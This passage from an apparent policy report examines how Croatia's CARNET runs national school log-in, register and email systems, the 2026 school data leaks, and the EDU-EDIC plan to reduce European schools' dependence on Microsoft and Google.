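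In return, the school must open an electronic identity for its pupils and staff in AAI@EduHr, an identity federation that lets them log in to many separate services with one school account. The school head appoints an employee as directory administrator to keep the list of accounts up to date. At the start of each school year, this person adds new pupils and teachers and deletes the accounts of those who have left. CARNET recommends giving the task to whoever keeps the pupil records, usually someone in the school office.

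Another employee, the resource administrator, needs training in information technology and is responsible for the general technical condition and security of the school's own systems. A national log-in service therefore relies on careful work in each school office. CARNET can protect its central servers, but it may not know that a teacher has changed jobs until the school updates its list.

Many schools struggle to find time for this work. In December 2025 the presidency of the Users' Council passed on complaints to CARNET that computer science teachers were overloaded, that schools needed new posts and that the extra work brought too little recognition. CARNET (2026) agreed in its written reply that the problems were real, but said it had no power over how schools divide or pay for work. It had already proposed to the ministry that schools have a separate post for an IT specialist, so that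 teachers could return to teaching.

### The e-Schools programme after the purchase

CARNET supplied schools with computer and network equipment through e-Schools, an EU-funded project it led. Its contracts for the project oblige each school's founder, typically a city or county, to appoint and pay someone for technical support. The founder may choose an outside provider or make an agreement with a school employee. If the founder fails to meet its financial obligations, CARNET can take steps under its own contract with the founder, but it cannot enforce payment of the support worker's fee, which the worker can pursue only in court.

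When a device breaks, the technical support worker reports the fault to CARNET's helpdesk. If the helpdesk cannot solve the problem, the supplier handles it while the device is under warranty. CARNET has no mandate or budget to replace equipment regularly, except for the devices that connect a school to its network. The EU project paid for the other equipment once and has no money to replace it. Because schools received so much equipment through one programme, many of them will probably need replacements at around the same time.

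CARNET also had no influence over a change to Microsoft licences that affected schools across the country. When schools complained, CARNET answered that Microsoft had changed its terms worldwide and that the ministry, not CARNET, negotiates and buys the licences.

A shared European service from EDU-EDIC would rely on the same support arrangements, because someone would still have to repair schools' laptops, create accounts and answer teachers' questions.

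### The class register and the systems behind it

Teachers use the electronic class register, e-Dnevnik, to record lessons, marks, absences, school trips and conversations with parents. The register depends on e-Matica, the national database of pupils and school staff. A school first assigns its pupils to classes and groups in e-Matica, and e-Dnevnik retrieves this structure. At the end of the year, the final marks have to go back to e-Matica, along with the other data schools need for pupils' certificates.

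Schools ran into difficulties at the start of the school year in autumn 2025, when e-Matica switched to a new version. CARNET's helpdesk worked day and night, seven days a week, while CARNET and the supplier corrected the faults. CARNET explained that e-Matica was extremely complex and connected to other key national education services. By the time CARNET replied to the Users' Council, e-Matica was running stably, but the transfer of marks from e-Dnevnik still did not work. CARNET promised to have the transfer ready by the end of the teaching year, when schools would need it.

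Both systems serve one country under one ministry, and the same institution coordinates them, but restoring data exchange between them still took months. Exchanging data among eight education systems, each with its own marks, certificates and laws, will be harder.

A national register can also be a poor fit for unusual schools. Staff at centres for children with disabilities told CARNET that they had to enter a substitute teacher separately for each subject, although one teacher may cover as many as ten subjects for the same group. They also had to keep attendance records in three places, because another official system counts days of absence and the e-Dnevnik reports they used counted hours. CARNET pointed them to a report that already counts days and agreed to consider several changes, but reminded them that it cannot alter e-Dnevnik without the ministry's consent. A European standard would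 add another level of approval, and schools with unusual needs would make up an even smaller share of users.

Parents use some of the same data through an application called CARNET data. They can request a meeting with the class teacher, and the application records when children leave school, according to CARNET's user instructions (2026). School heads and specialist staff can view the entries. CARNET's *Privacy Policy* describes another portal where schools can manage consents for the use of personal data and set up communication groups for staff, parents and pupils.

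CARNET also supports enrolment in kindergartens, primary schools, secondary schools and student dormitories, as well as adult education and the choice of textbooks. Its figures from December 2026 imply about 1.4 million users in all, equivalent to more than a third of Croatia's population, although the total may include accounts of people who have left school. CARNET runs an analytical system that stores data from its services and studies patterns in learning. This may help schools, but it gives CARNET another large collection of data to protect.

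### The leak of June 2026

On Sunday 28 June 2026, Croatian media reported that someone had posted an encrypted file of school data on an internet forum. The file allegedly held 563,509 unique records, according to Net.hr's *Procurila gomila podataka iz škola, izdali posebno upozorenje* (2026). The ministry later said it had learned of the post that morning. Glas Slavonije's *CARNET istražuje navodno curenje podataka više od 560 tisuća učenika i nastavnika* (2026) carried CARNET's first statement, made that evening. CARNET said it had begun a technical and forensic analysis to find out whether the data was genuine, how much there was, where it came from and how it had become public.

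By Tuesday CARNET had told Furjan (2026), in *Skandal*, that the records contained people's names, email addresses, schools and roles, such as pupil or teacher. It had found no sign of a threat to passwords or log-in systems and saw no reason for users to change their passwords. 24sata's *AZOP pokrenuo nadzor nad CARNET-om* reported that CARNET also said neither the class register nor online enrolment was in danger. A week after the leak there was still no evidence of stolen passwords or personal identification numbers, according to tportal's *Što čeka učenike i roditelje nakon curenja podataka?* (2026).

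Names and email addresses are less sensitive than marks or health records, but they make fraud easier. The security experts Alen Delić and Marko Gulan told tportal that the data were valuable for phishing, in which criminals send messages that appear to come from someone the recipient trusts. A message that addresses a child by name and mentions the right school is more convincing than a generic one. Within a day of the first reports, school heads warned pupils and staff about suspicious emails and payment requests, according to *Veliki incident u Hrvatskoj, pogođeno više od 500.000 ljudi* (Šiljeg, 2026).

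The most important open question was where the file came from. CARNET's preliminary finding was that the data had not come from any of its services and had features that pointed to third-party systems. CARNET had brought in independent forensic experts, which gives the finding some weight, but it was an early result and CARNET had an interest in not being the source.

"Third party" could also mean several things. If the data came from a company working for CARNET, CARNET would have to explain why the company had the data and how it had checked the company's security. If a school had given the data to a service it chose itself, the school would bear more of the responsibility. Someone might also have assembled the file from several sources, so there may be no single operator that lost all of it.

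Within days, Croatia's data protection authority, AZOP, opened an urgent investigation of CARNET on its own initiative and said it would extend the investigation to any other organisations it found to be connected with the leak. On 29 June, Miljuš (2026) reported in *U istragu o curenju podataka uključila se i SOA* that SOA, the national security and intelligence agency, had also joined the inquiry.

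AZOP also said that it had not yet received an official report of a data breach. EU law gives the organisation responsible for the data 72 hours to report a breach that may put people at risk, starting when it learns of the breach. If that organisation first heard of the leak on Sunday morning, as the ministry did, it had until Wednesday morning. Furjan's article appeared early on Tuesday, so the lack of a report did not yet show that anyone had broken the rule.

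### Alleged warnings and an alleged sale

A more serious accusation followed on 6 July. A pupil's parent claimed to have alerted the authorities before the leak, according to Bačan (2026), *Roditelj učenika tvrdi da je alarmirao nadležne*, in the daily newspaper Jutarnji list. If the authorities failed to act on a specific warning about the system the data later came from, they could have prevented the leak. So far this is one person's claim. To confirm it, investigators would need to establish when the parent wrote, to whom and about which weakness, and whether that weakness was connected to the published file.

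Accounts also differ on where the data appeared. Net.hr wrote that it was on an internet forum, while Jutarnji list and tportal wrote that it was on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. Both may be right, because some forums operate on the dark web. Jutarnji list also connected the leak with a sale. The file's publication is much better established, since CARNET and the ministry both responded to it, but neither is known to have confirmed that anyone offered the data for money. The difference may matter little to the pupils, because people can copy a file from a forum without paying for it.

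In Net.hr's *Nakon curenja podataka iz CARNET-a* (2026), the political party Most criticised the institutions, complaining that the public learns of such attacks late or from third parties and that nobody faces real penalties. People did hear of this leak from the media first, but CARNET responded the same day, so a charge of long delay would hold only if CARNET or the ministry had known earlier. The party also spoke of a hacked institution, a claim that contradicts CARNET's preliminary finding and that no published evidence has confirmed.

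The forensic investigation was still under way on 6 July. As far as is known, neither the forensic experts nor AZOP had published any findings by early December. More than five months after the leak, the public therefore still had no confirmed explanation of where the data came from, who took them or whether anyone had ignored a warning. A complicated investigation can take this long, and the authorities may have reasons to keep some details secret. But schools need to know whether the weakness that led to the leak still exists, and CARNET or AZOP could tell them without describing it.

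### The incident at a supplier in December

On 4 December 2026 CARNET announced another incident, this time in the internal systems of an outside supplier. It affected the records of 24,545 users, about 1.75% of the total, according to HRT's *Sigurnosni incident u CARNET-u, kompromitirani podaci 24.545 korisnika* (2026). Those affected were 12,926 pupils, 5,396 teachers, 5,394 parents, and 829 school heads and specialist staff. The records contained names, email addresses, user names, roles and OIBs, the personal identification numbers that Croatian authorities and many companies use.

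The database also held the OIBs of about 7,300 people who had no user account. Together, the two groups make up the 32,000 people reported in Matanović (2026), *Novi incident u hrvatskom školskom sustavu, CARNET*. The supplier's report did not confirm that anyone had taken data out of its system, although according to the headline these people's OIBs had leaked.

CARNET said the intruders had not reached its own infrastructure and the exposed data did not include marks, passwords, home addresses or telephone numbers. It reported the incident to AZOP, informed affected users by email and through its notification system, and announced legal action against the supplier once it had established the facts. National CERT warned that criminals might use the data to pose as banks, public institutions or customer support.

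| | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 563,509 records, allegedly | 24,545 user records, plus about 7,300 people with only an OIB |
| **Data** | Name, email address, school, role | Name, email address, user name, role, OIB |
| **Source** | Not established; CARNET suspected a third party | Internal systems of a CARNET supplier |
| **Did outsiders obtain the data?** | Yes, someone published the file | Not confirmed |
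| **Report to AZOP** | None by 30 June, according to AZOP | CARNET submitted a report |

The December incident affected far fewer people, but the data were more sensitive in one respect, because a person normally keeps the same OIB for life but can change an email address and will leave a school. No public evidence connects the two incidents. They involved different kinds of data, and CARNET has identified the source of only the second.

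CARNET's public account was also clearer in December. CARNET gave exact numbers for each group, named the kinds of data and contacted the people affected. It may have learned from June, but the December case was also easier because the supplier could identify the database involved. HRT's report does not give the date of the intrusion or the date CARNET learned of it, so it is impossible to judge how quickly CARNET or the supplier acted.

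### One operator for every school

The two incidents give critics of central school systems a strong argument. If each school kept its records on its own server, one break-in would usually expose the data of a few hundred people. A file with more than half a million records is possible only where someone has combined data from many schools. Centralization also caused the trouble with e-Matica in 2025, which involved no attacker, because a fault in one national system can disrupt every school that uses it.

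Leaving each school to protect itself would probably be worse. The work would fall to the overloaded teachers and office workers who already maintain the accounts, and some technical support workers have had trouble getting paid. A small school could not keep a security specialist on duty and might never notice that someone had copied its records. Many schools would also buy the same few commercial products, so a failure at one company could still expose hundreds of schools. CARNET would not be there to trace the affected users or take the supplier to court.

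CARNET can reduce the risk without giving up central operation, most obviously by limiting the data that suppliers receive and keep. In December a break-in at a supplier exposed fewer than 2% of users, apparently because the database contained only part of the whole. But the same database held the OIBs of about 7,300 people who had no account. There may be a good reason, such as an unfinished registration, but AZOP should ask for it.

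CARNET could also publish the results of independent security tests in general terms, and give people a way to report weaknesses and receive a dated reply. A dated reply from the spring of 2026, if one exists, could settle the dispute over the parent's warning. Both measures need staff time and support from the ministry, but not a larger network or new equipment for schools.

These questions will arise again on a larger scale if EDU-EDIC runs its own services. If the consortium hired contractors to run a common service, a single failure could expose the data of pupils in all eight countries, and CARNET would have to explain to Croatian parents an incident at a company it had not chosen.

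## Dependence on suppliers outside Europe, and shared log-in, standards and cloud services

The founders of EDU-EDIC want schools to depend less on technology from outside the EU. The best evidence of this dependence is two studies that the Dutch education ministry commissioned from the research firm Dialogic and relied on in its letter of July 2026. No comparable Croatian study is publicly known. CARNET's descriptions of its services show that Croatian schools have the same American office software as Dutch schools, but Croatian public institutions control the pupils' and teachers' accounts. Croatia is therefore ahead of the Netherlands on log-in, the part of the problem that the Dutch ministers put first.

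### What Dutch schools and universities use

In *Afhankelijkheid en autonomie*, de Moor, Stone and colleagues (2025) examined the applications available in primary and secondary education for 13 functions, such as file storage, testing and video calls. They looked up who makes each application, who hosts it and, where possible, its market share. They also held two group interviews with school boards, eight interviews with suppliers and IT management firms, and four focus groups. Google and Microsoft declined to attend a session where the researchers presented their findings to suppliers, but discussed the findings with the researchers separately.

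IT managers, experts and buyers told the researchers that about 95% of school boards use Microsoft 365 for administration and communication. Google Workspace is the most common package in teaching, with an estimated share of 60% to 80%, mainly because many classes work on Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's operating system. Many boards use both. More than 1.2 million pupils have a Microsoft licence, but many of them, especially in primary schools, use it mainly to log in to other services.

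These figures are informed estimates. Most of the surveys behind the market shares were several years old and reached only some of the boards. The Dutch state secretary at the time expected that use had grown since then, so the figures are more likely too low than too high.

A second study, *Big tech in OCW-sectoren* (de Moor, Urselmann and van Vugt, 2026), covers vocational colleges, higher education, science, culture, media and heritage. It draws on existing documents and two rounds of interviews, and does not examine individual applications. It cites an estimate that at least 87% of higher education institutions use Microsoft for email. Dependence is much lower for website hosting, where Microsoft has 19% and Amazon 9%, and a quarter of institutions use SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. Moving a website to another host disrupts staff less than changing the email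 system.

Schools also depend on companies outside Europe for devices. The Rathenau Instituut (2025), a Dutch institute that studies how technology affects society, points out that Dutch pupils work on Google Chromebooks, Microsoft laptops and Apple iPads. EDU-EDIC has announced no plans for devices, so any European software it promotes would have to run on these devices.

### Whether a foreign government could cut schools off

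The Dutch government considers a dependence strategic and risky when the country relies on a few suppliers outside the EU, the product is crucial to public interests, and there is a real chance that supply will stop. In their study of schools, de Moor and colleagues concluded that Microsoft's and Google's services met the first two conditions, because an interruption would do schools great damage. They judged in December 2025 that the third was not yet met, although the risk had grown.

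The researchers knew of one case in which Microsoft had stopped a service because of American sanctions. In May 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft told the researchers that the sanctions were aimed at an individual, not at the Netherlands, and had also affected other services, such as credit cards. The court later chose the German package openDesk to replace Microsoft 365. The researchers thought the American government was much more likely to use pressure to weaken European regulation of technology companies than to cut off schools.

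The ministers' letter goes further, treating possible political pressure as a reason to act now, before anyone has shown that an interruption is likely. This is defensible, because replacing a school's systems takes years and an interruption could come without warning. How much to spend on protection against that risk is still a political judgement, which the studies do not settle.

Access to school data by American authorities is a separate concern. Microsoft and Google already store most data from European schools in the EU, but they remain subject to American law. Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data that an American company holds abroad. An assessment for the Dutch government found it highly likely that Microsoft would contest such a demand. It described the risk for Dutch schools as limited.

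### Croatian accounts and American software

Every pupil and employee of a Croatian primary or secondary school gets a free account in the form firstname.lastname@skole.hr, according to CARNET's *ID card*, the English page on its CARNET id system. They can use it to activate Microsoft 365, Google Workspace or both. Users activate Microsoft 365 once on a CARNET portal and then open the tools directly on Microsoft's website, as CARNET's *Microsoft 365 for Schools* explains. They pay nothing, because the education ministry buys the licences.

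CARNET doesn't say on either page how many people have activated these services, so there is no Croatian figure to compare with the Dutch 95%. The ministry's national purchase and the complaints from schools when Microsoft changed its licences suggest that use is widespread.

| | Dutch schools | Croatian schools |
|---|---|---|
| **Account used to log in** | Microsoft or Google, about half each | skole.hr account, created by the school in CARNET's system |
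| **Administration and communication** | Microsoft 365 at about 95% of school boards | Microsoft 365 available to everyone, number of users unknown |
| **Teaching** | Google Workspace, 60% to 80% | Google Workspace available to everyone, number of users unknown |
| **Email** | Included in the Microsoft and Google packages | CARNET's own system, Outlook or Gmail |

CARNET runs its own email service on Zimbra software. A Croatian school that lost access to Outlook could therefore move its email there, but not the shared documents and online classes its teachers had created in Microsoft's tools.

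Slovenia, another founder of EDU-EDIC, has also bought Microsoft products centrally. In guidance on gov.si (2023), its education ministry advised institutions to buy new computers with the cheapest suitable version of Windows, because existing contracts allowed them to install a better one. The advice was a sensible way to save money, but it also shows how a national contract can make one supplier's product the normal choice for every new computer.

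### How a school becomes locked in

Schools usually become dependent on one supplier without deciding to. For example, an imaginary school with 500 pupils and 50 staff buys an American office package because it is cheap and works well, and gives everyone an account. Teachers save their lesson plans in the supplier's storage, share calendars and set up an online group for each class. The school then buys a reading app and a maths app, and pupils log in to both with the same accounts.

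Five years later the school wants to leave. EU data protection law gives it a right to take data with it, and Google and Microsoft provide tools for this, but staff have to export email, calendars and files separately and load them into the new system. They must also decide again who may open which folder, reconnect the reading and maths apps, and train 50 colleagues. Each task is manageable, but together they take so much time that de Moor and colleagues concluded that schools are in practice locked in, even though they are theoretically free to leave.

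Replacing only one part of the package can be just as awkward. BigBlueButton, an open-source program for online lessons, connects to Moodle but not to the other learning platforms that Dutch schools use. A school on one of these other platforms will find it easier to use Microsoft Teams or Google Meet, which usually connect to it, even if the school prefers BigBlueButton.

Once a school is locked in, the supplier can change the terms. On 1 August 2024 Microsoft limited the storage available to education customers. A school with large archives then had to delete files, find more storage or begin the kind of move described above.

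In the 2026 study by de Moor and colleagues, school boards said they would not take the initiative to switch. About a third of Dutch boards run only one school. Vocational colleges also knew the risks but saw no urgency while lessons continued as normal. Interviewees expected that a steep price rise or a major security incident would quickly change this.

### One log-in, step by step

An identity federation keeps a pupil's account separate from the services they use. The example below follows Ana, an imaginary Croatian pupil who uses a maths app connected to AAI@EduHr, the Croatian federation.

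1. When Ana starts school, the employee who manages the school's accounts creates one for her. It contains facts about her, known as attributes, such as her name, email address, school and role.
2. Ana opens the maths app and chooses to log in with her school account. The app does not ask for her password but sends her browser to the federation's log-in service.
3. Ana enters her skole.hr user name and password there. The service checks them against the account her school maintains.
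4. If they are correct, the log-in service sends the app a digitally signed message confirming who has logged in. The message contains only the attributes that the app is allowed to receive.
5. The app checks the signature, recognises Ana and opens the exercise where she stopped the day before.

The app never receives Ana's password, so a thief could not steal it by breaking into the app. Ana also has only one password to remember, and her school can block her access to every connected service by closing one account.

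The attributes in step 4 determine how much information the app receives about her. A maths app needs a code that stays the same between visits, and perhaps her year group, but it can work without her name. The national pupil register, e-Matica, has to identify its users with much more certainty, and class teachers log in to it with their AAI@EduHr details, according to CARNET's *e-Matica*. Dutch schools use a pseudonymous code called ECK-ID to exchange data about pupils with suppliers of learning materials. If every app received full names and email addresses instead, each would hold a list much like the one leaked in Croatia in June 2026.

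Many Dutch pupils log in to learning apps such as Gynzy and Squla with a Google or Microsoft account. If Ana did the same, the American company would check her password in step 3. If the company's log-in service failed, or the company suspended her school's accounts, she could not open the maths app, even if the app itself was working on a server in Zagreb. The company could also see which services she opened and when. If her school later changed supplier, the app might not recognise her new account, and she could lose her saved work.

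A log-in federation does not solve this problem if a foreign company holds the accounts. Dutch pupils can use one log-in for many services through the Entree federation, which Kennisnet runs for schools, and students in vocational and higher education can do so through SURFconext. But when a school's accounts are with Microsoft, the federation relies on Microsoft to check the password. If Microsoft's service doesn't respond, the pupil can't log in to the Dutch services either.

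For this reason the Dutch ministers are promoting eduID, an account that belongs to the student rather than to an institution. Students can keep it before, during and after their studies. Vocational and higher education institutions have agreed that all of them will use it by 2031, according to the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap. The agreement does not include primary and secondary schools, which EDU-EDIC seems most likely to serve.

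### What Croatia already has

AAI@EduHr, the common log-in system, began regular operation on 1 March 2006. SRCE, the University of Zagreb's computing centre, set it up with CARNET and still coordinates it. The system has more than a million electronic identities from 239 institutions, which people can use for 944 services, according to GÉANT's *AAI@EduHr*. CARNET's skole.hr accounts make up nearly 75% of the identities. In 2025 more than 700,000 people used the system at least once, and SRCE (2026) counted over 54 million successful log-ins, or about 77 per person.

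If Microsoft's services failed, Croatian teachers could therefore still open the class register with their skole.hr accounts, but they would lose access to files and online classes at Microsoft. It is less clear whether access to Microsoft's services depends on the Croatian log-in system, because CARNET's page on Microsoft 365 does not state which of the two checks the password after activation. If only Microsoft checks it, a school that closes a former teacher's skole.hr account would also need to make sure that the Microsoft account is closed.

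A single national log-in has the same risk as other central systems, because a failure at SRCE or CARNET could lock hundreds of thousands of people out of many services at once. In 2024 attackers flooded SURF with traffic to try to overload its systems.

EDU-EDIC could build a common log-in without storing all pupils' accounts in one European database. National federations can agree to trust each other's log-ins, as they already do in research and higher education through the worldwide network eduGAIN. Croatia's federation, AAI@EduHr, was the first to connect to eduGAIN, in 2007, and the connection gives Croatian users access to thousands of services abroad. In a similar system for schools, Croatian pupils would log in through their national federation, and a Finnish or French service would accept that log-in.

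The hard part would be agreeing on what the messages mean. Croatia had to write two national descriptions of attributes, one for people and one for institutions, before its own services could work together. The eight countries would need common definitions of terms such as "pupil" and "class teacher", shared security requirements for accounts, and rules on which data about children may cross a border. A GÉANT task force already works on common log-in specifications for education, so the consortium could build on its work. CARNET and SRCE would have useful experience to offer, and Croatia might prefer linked federations because it could keep its current system.

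### Open standards for learning software

An open standard is a published set of rules that any company can follow so that its product works with others. Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI), for example, lets a learning platform open an outside exercise program for a pupil, tell the program which course the pupil comes from and receive the score afterwards. If both products support LTI, a school can replace either more easily. Without such a standard, someone has to write a separate connection for every pair of products, and small companies will usually write one only for the most popular platforms.

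In the Netherlands, the Edu-V programme is drawing up common rules for schools and suppliers, and awards a quality mark to products that follow them. The ministers admit that not all parties use the agreed standards consistently. Standards do little to help a school switch suppliers if suppliers can ignore them.

When de Moor and colleagues wrote their study of schools, Microsoft and Google took part in Edu-V only through consultation groups. The researchers wanted more pressure on both companies to join the working groups, since rules that do not bind the two largest suppliers will have limited effect. They also warned that big companies can send more staff to such groups and shape a standard in their own interest. They recommended that an independent public body lead the process and that buyers write the results into their contracts.

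EDU-EDIC could be that body for eight countries at once. An American company would find it harder to ignore a requirement in the contracts of eight governments than one in the contracts of the Netherlands or Croatia alone.

### Shared hosting and the proposed cloud law

Schools can also share servers. A public institution or cooperative runs the machines, or rents them from a European company, and offers storage and applications to all its members. The Dutch ministers are considering cloud services from SURF, stricter conditions when schools buy commercial cloud services and, in the longer term, a cloud that the Dutch government is developing for itself.

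Who owns a hosting company matters more for protection from foreign law than where its data centre is. An American company with a data centre in Amsterdam is still under American jurisdiction. A European company's data centre avoids this, but it probably contains American chips and software, so even a shared European cloud would only reduce dependence on suppliers outside Europe.

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to strengthen European alternatives and expand cloud and data centre capacity. The Act is part of a package on technological sovereignty that also included an open-source software strategy. The Dutch ministries are studying a minimum "sovereignty score" for suppliers of essential education services, which they say fits the proposal. A common European score would help EDU-EDIC compare offers from eight countries, but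 the European Parliament and the Council must first agree on the law and may change it.

### Open-source software and the first results

Anyone may inspect, run and change the code of open-source software, so an institution can keep using a program after its maker raises prices, changes direction or closes. To do this, the institution needs staff who can maintain the program or the money to pay someone else to.

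SURF tested this when the company behind ownCloud, the software for its file-sharing service, changed owners and direction. After six months of preparation, SURF moved tens of thousands of users to Nextcloud in a single weekend, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch Surf tests practical route out of Big Tech dependency*. SURF's programme manager Wladimir Mufty said the move would have been impossible with a closed system. The case is good evidence for open source, but the move was unusually easy because Nextcloud started in 2016 as a copy of ownCloud's code and the service only stored and shared files. A school that left Microsoft 365 would also have to replace email, calendars, online classes and its log-in.

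SURF also offers a fuller Nextcloud package with video calls, chat and calendars. Thirty institutions have it, but only 1,500 to 2,000 people use it. Another pilot tests PeerTube for video, partly because YouTube's rules can block Dutch teaching videos about drugs or breast cancer. SURF offers its members 14 cloud services in all, and most institutions still choose the American ones.

The University of Groningen is more ambitious and wants to be independent of the large technology companies by 2030. It has budgeted €500,000 for 2027, rising to €1.5 million in 2030. Everyone at the university already has access to a limited version of Nextcloud. Its experience will be useful for EDU-EDIC, but unlike a university, most primary schools have no IT department or adult users.

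The Dutch pilots have shown that the software works and that a competent organisation can run it for many users, but not yet that teachers will choose it when Microsoft's tools remain available. To find out, de Moor and colleagues suggested trials at large and very small school boards, with a requirement to record what went wrong. CARNET could organise such a trial in Croatia without changing any log-ins, for example by offering a few schools Nextcloud through their skole.hr accounts.

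### Buying together

Vocational and higher education institutions in the Netherlands spend 5% to 8% of their budgets on digital services. Schools and universities are therefore large customers together, and they already negotiate jointly for some products. SIVON, the cooperative of school boards, plays a leading part in purchasing Google Workspace, and a consortium that includes SURF negotiates with Microsoft. Joint assessments of privacy risks have also produced measures that every school board can adopt.

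These negotiations have brought low prices but not a wider choice of suppliers, and they may have made it harder for competitors to enter the market. The recommended price of Google's Education Plus licence is about €5 per user per year. Microsoft charges about €70 for a staff licence, half the normal price, and includes pupils for free. If the Microsoft price is also annual, a school with 500 pupils and 50 staff would pay roughly €2,750 a year to Google or €3,500 to Microsoft. A young European company would struggle to offer a complete package at these prices.

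If EDU-EDIC asks only for the lowest price, it will probably strengthen the same suppliers. The Dutch ministers want to examine other conditions, including data exchange with competing products, a preference for open source or European products, and a plan for leaving the supplier. Such a plan could require the supplier to hand over all of a school's files in a usable form within a fixed period. Requiring this would cost much less than building a new office suite, and it would help schools that stay with Microsoft as well as those that leave.

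The Croatian ministry could add such conditions to its national purchase of Microsoft licences, whereas Dutch ministers have to persuade hundreds of boards.

### European EdTech firms on American clouds

EDU-EDIC also plans to support European EdTech firms, and the Dutch sector shows why they might need help. The number of EdTech companies in the Netherlands grew from about 407 in 2021 to 475 in 2024, according to Erasmus Centre for Entrepreneurship's *Strengthening the Dutch EdTech Entrepreneurial Ecosystem*. New firms can find early funding, but few raise the larger sums they need to grow. In one comparison, Dutch firms raised about $31 million in 12 deals, while French firms raised about $97 million.

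Slow sales are part of the reason. A small team may have enough money for 6 to 12 months, but selling a product to schools can take 12 to 24. A firm that misses the annual purchasing period may have to wait another year. Public money has sometimes helped. One founder used a government grant to keep a platform free for teachers, and more than 10,000 adopted it. The consortium could offer similar support, but a grant only postpones the problem unless schools eventually buy the product.

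A common set of requirements might help more. A Slovenian firm that wants to sell in Croatia and France has to connect to different log-in systems and prove its security separately in each country. If EDU-EDIC's members accepted one test, the firm could spend the money it saved on its product. It would still have to adapt the content to each language and curriculum, which may be most of the work for a reading app. Croatian companies would also face more foreign competition at home.

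Schools that buy from European firms can still depend on American ones. Magister, a widely used Dutch system for school administration and learning, runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, as do products from the Dutch publisher ThiemeMeulenhoff. Basispoort, which 1.5 million Dutch pupils use to reach their learning materials, uses Azure for its log-in. A Dutch school that stopped using Microsoft 365 could still lose access to its timetable and lessons if Azure failed.

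Small suppliers have good reasons for this choice. They can rent more capacity when schools return in September and stop paying for it in the summer. They also get security they could not afford to build themselves, and their products connect easily to the tools schools already use. Through a closer partnership, the education company Sanoma has built its learning platform Bingel into Microsoft Teams, which led Kennisnet to ask whether competitors could get the same terms and what access Microsoft has to pupils' data.

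If EDU-EDIC required European hosting immediately, it would hurt many of the firms it wants to help. It could first ask suppliers to disclose where and with whom they host their products, then pay part of the cost of moving to European hosts. Foreign ownership is another risk. Large Dutch technology investments usually involve foreign investors, and school boards told de Moor and colleagues that big companies sometimes take over promising alternatives. A product developed partly with public money could therefore end up with an American owner. The funding conditions could protect schools by requiring open code or giving them a right to keep using the product.

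### Cost, quality and who is in control

European alternatives will almost certainly cost more at first. Both Dialogic studies say so, and the licence prices above help explain why. Schools would also have to pay for training and for staff to move the data. Supporters reply that today's low prices may not last and that a school with no alternative will have to accept an increase. This is a fair argument for having a credible way to leave, but it doesn't show that every school should leave now. In the 2026 study, de Moor and colleagues accept that an institution may reasonably keep an American product if the benefits are large and it considers an interruption unlikely.

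Dutch school boards also found the alternatives less well integrated, harder to use and less well supported. Microsoft and Google score well on security, and argue that they can invest far more in it than smaller competitors. Mufty answers that a product improves only when people use it, and that schools waiting for a perfect copy of Microsoft 365 will never get one. Universities can probably wait for a product to improve, but a primary school teacher whose lesson stops when a video call fails has less reason to be patient. File storage would therefore be a safer place to start than live lessons.

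Vocational colleges also have reason to keep Microsoft, because employers want graduates who know the software used at work. But if colleges teach only Microsoft products, future employers will have reason to buy them because graduates will know them. Students who learn two office packages are probably better prepared than those who know one well.

A European project may also repeat work that countries have already done. Germany has the school platform Logineo, Belgium has Smartschool, and Croatia has its own accounts, email and log-in. If EDU-EDIC built new versions of these, its members would pay twice, and CARNET would have to run the old and new systems side by side for years. Connecting existing systems and sharing their code would avoid much of this duplication, but members would still have to compromise. SURF divides the costs of shared services proportionally among its members, but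 no single institution can decide their features, such as the background colour in Mufty's example.

School boards could also object that it is unfair to expect them to give up Microsoft 365 when ministries and the Dutch tax authority use Microsoft products themselves. That objection weakened somewhat on 10 July 2026, when the tax authority paused its introduction of Microsoft 365 after the government's IT advisers criticised the plan. On the same day, five Dutch regulators called on public bodies and businesses to make digital autonomy central to their IT purchasing.

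A harder objection to answer is that European public ownership does not by itself protect pupils or teachers. De Moor and colleagues found that alternatives to Google's and Microsoft's products share several of their weaknesses, including lock-in and a lack of transparency, though on a smaller scale. Croatia had two school data incidents in 2026, and the second, which CARNET announced on 4 December, happened at one of CARNET's suppliers. A European company can also collect too much data, and a ministry can demand more information about pupils than it needs.

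Teachers may not gain much freedom either. In a lecture on digital autonomy, José van Dijck (2026), a Dutch professor of media and digital society, distinguishes the autonomy of pupils and teachers from that of institutions. EDU-EDIC mainly promises autonomy to institutions and states. A ministry could become fully independent of Microsoft and then require every teacher to use one public platform with one way of setting and marking homework, which would leave teachers with less choice than before.

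Public control does have the advantage that citizens and schools can demand changes from a government that they cannot demand from a US company. How much this helps depends on whether they have a practical way to make those demands. EDU-EDIC could give teachers seats on the groups that choose its standards and let schools refuse individual applications while keeping the common log-in, but neither arrangement has been announced.

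## How school data could move securely between institutions

A common log-in would let a Slovenian service recognise a Croatian pupil, but it would not transfer the pupil's marks or support plan to a Slovenian school. Schools need a separate arrangement for exchanging records, and EDU-EDIC's plans for one are still general. The European Commission's outline covers common standards, governance and secure exchange. These should make data portable between systems and allow responsible reuse for purposes other than those for which schools collected the data. In the Commission's press release on the launch, Mînzatu spoke of secure exchange "across educational institutions", so the members probably want schools to exchange data with each other as well as report to ministries.

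No public technical specification appears to exist so far. The project description in the Statutes may go into more detail, but the consortium doesn't have to publish it.

DUO's *Programma van Eisen* (2026), a comparable Dutch specification, gives an idea of the work ahead. It sets out how secondary schools exchange data with DUO, the Dutch government's education agency. Although it covers only one type of school and one agency in one country, it is 175 pages long and in its fourth version. The July 2026 update added message formats for enrolments and exam results, and replaced a term for the code that identifies a school.

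### What a secure exchange consists of

Two systems can exchange a record automatically only if both give each field the same meaning. A 5 is the top mark in Croatia, but a fail in the Netherlands, where marks go up to 10, and a very poor result in France, where they go up to 20. A shared format therefore has to include the scale as well as the number. It also has to define dates, subjects, school years and types of support.

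The format can also protect privacy. In *Good for all in the digital world*, Bok, Ferrell and colleagues describe how designers at 1EdTech, the organisation behind the LTI standard, do this. The designers can make personal fields optional, so that a message is valid without them. They can also replace a name with a code, or put sensitive data in a separate part of the message that only someone with an extra key can open.

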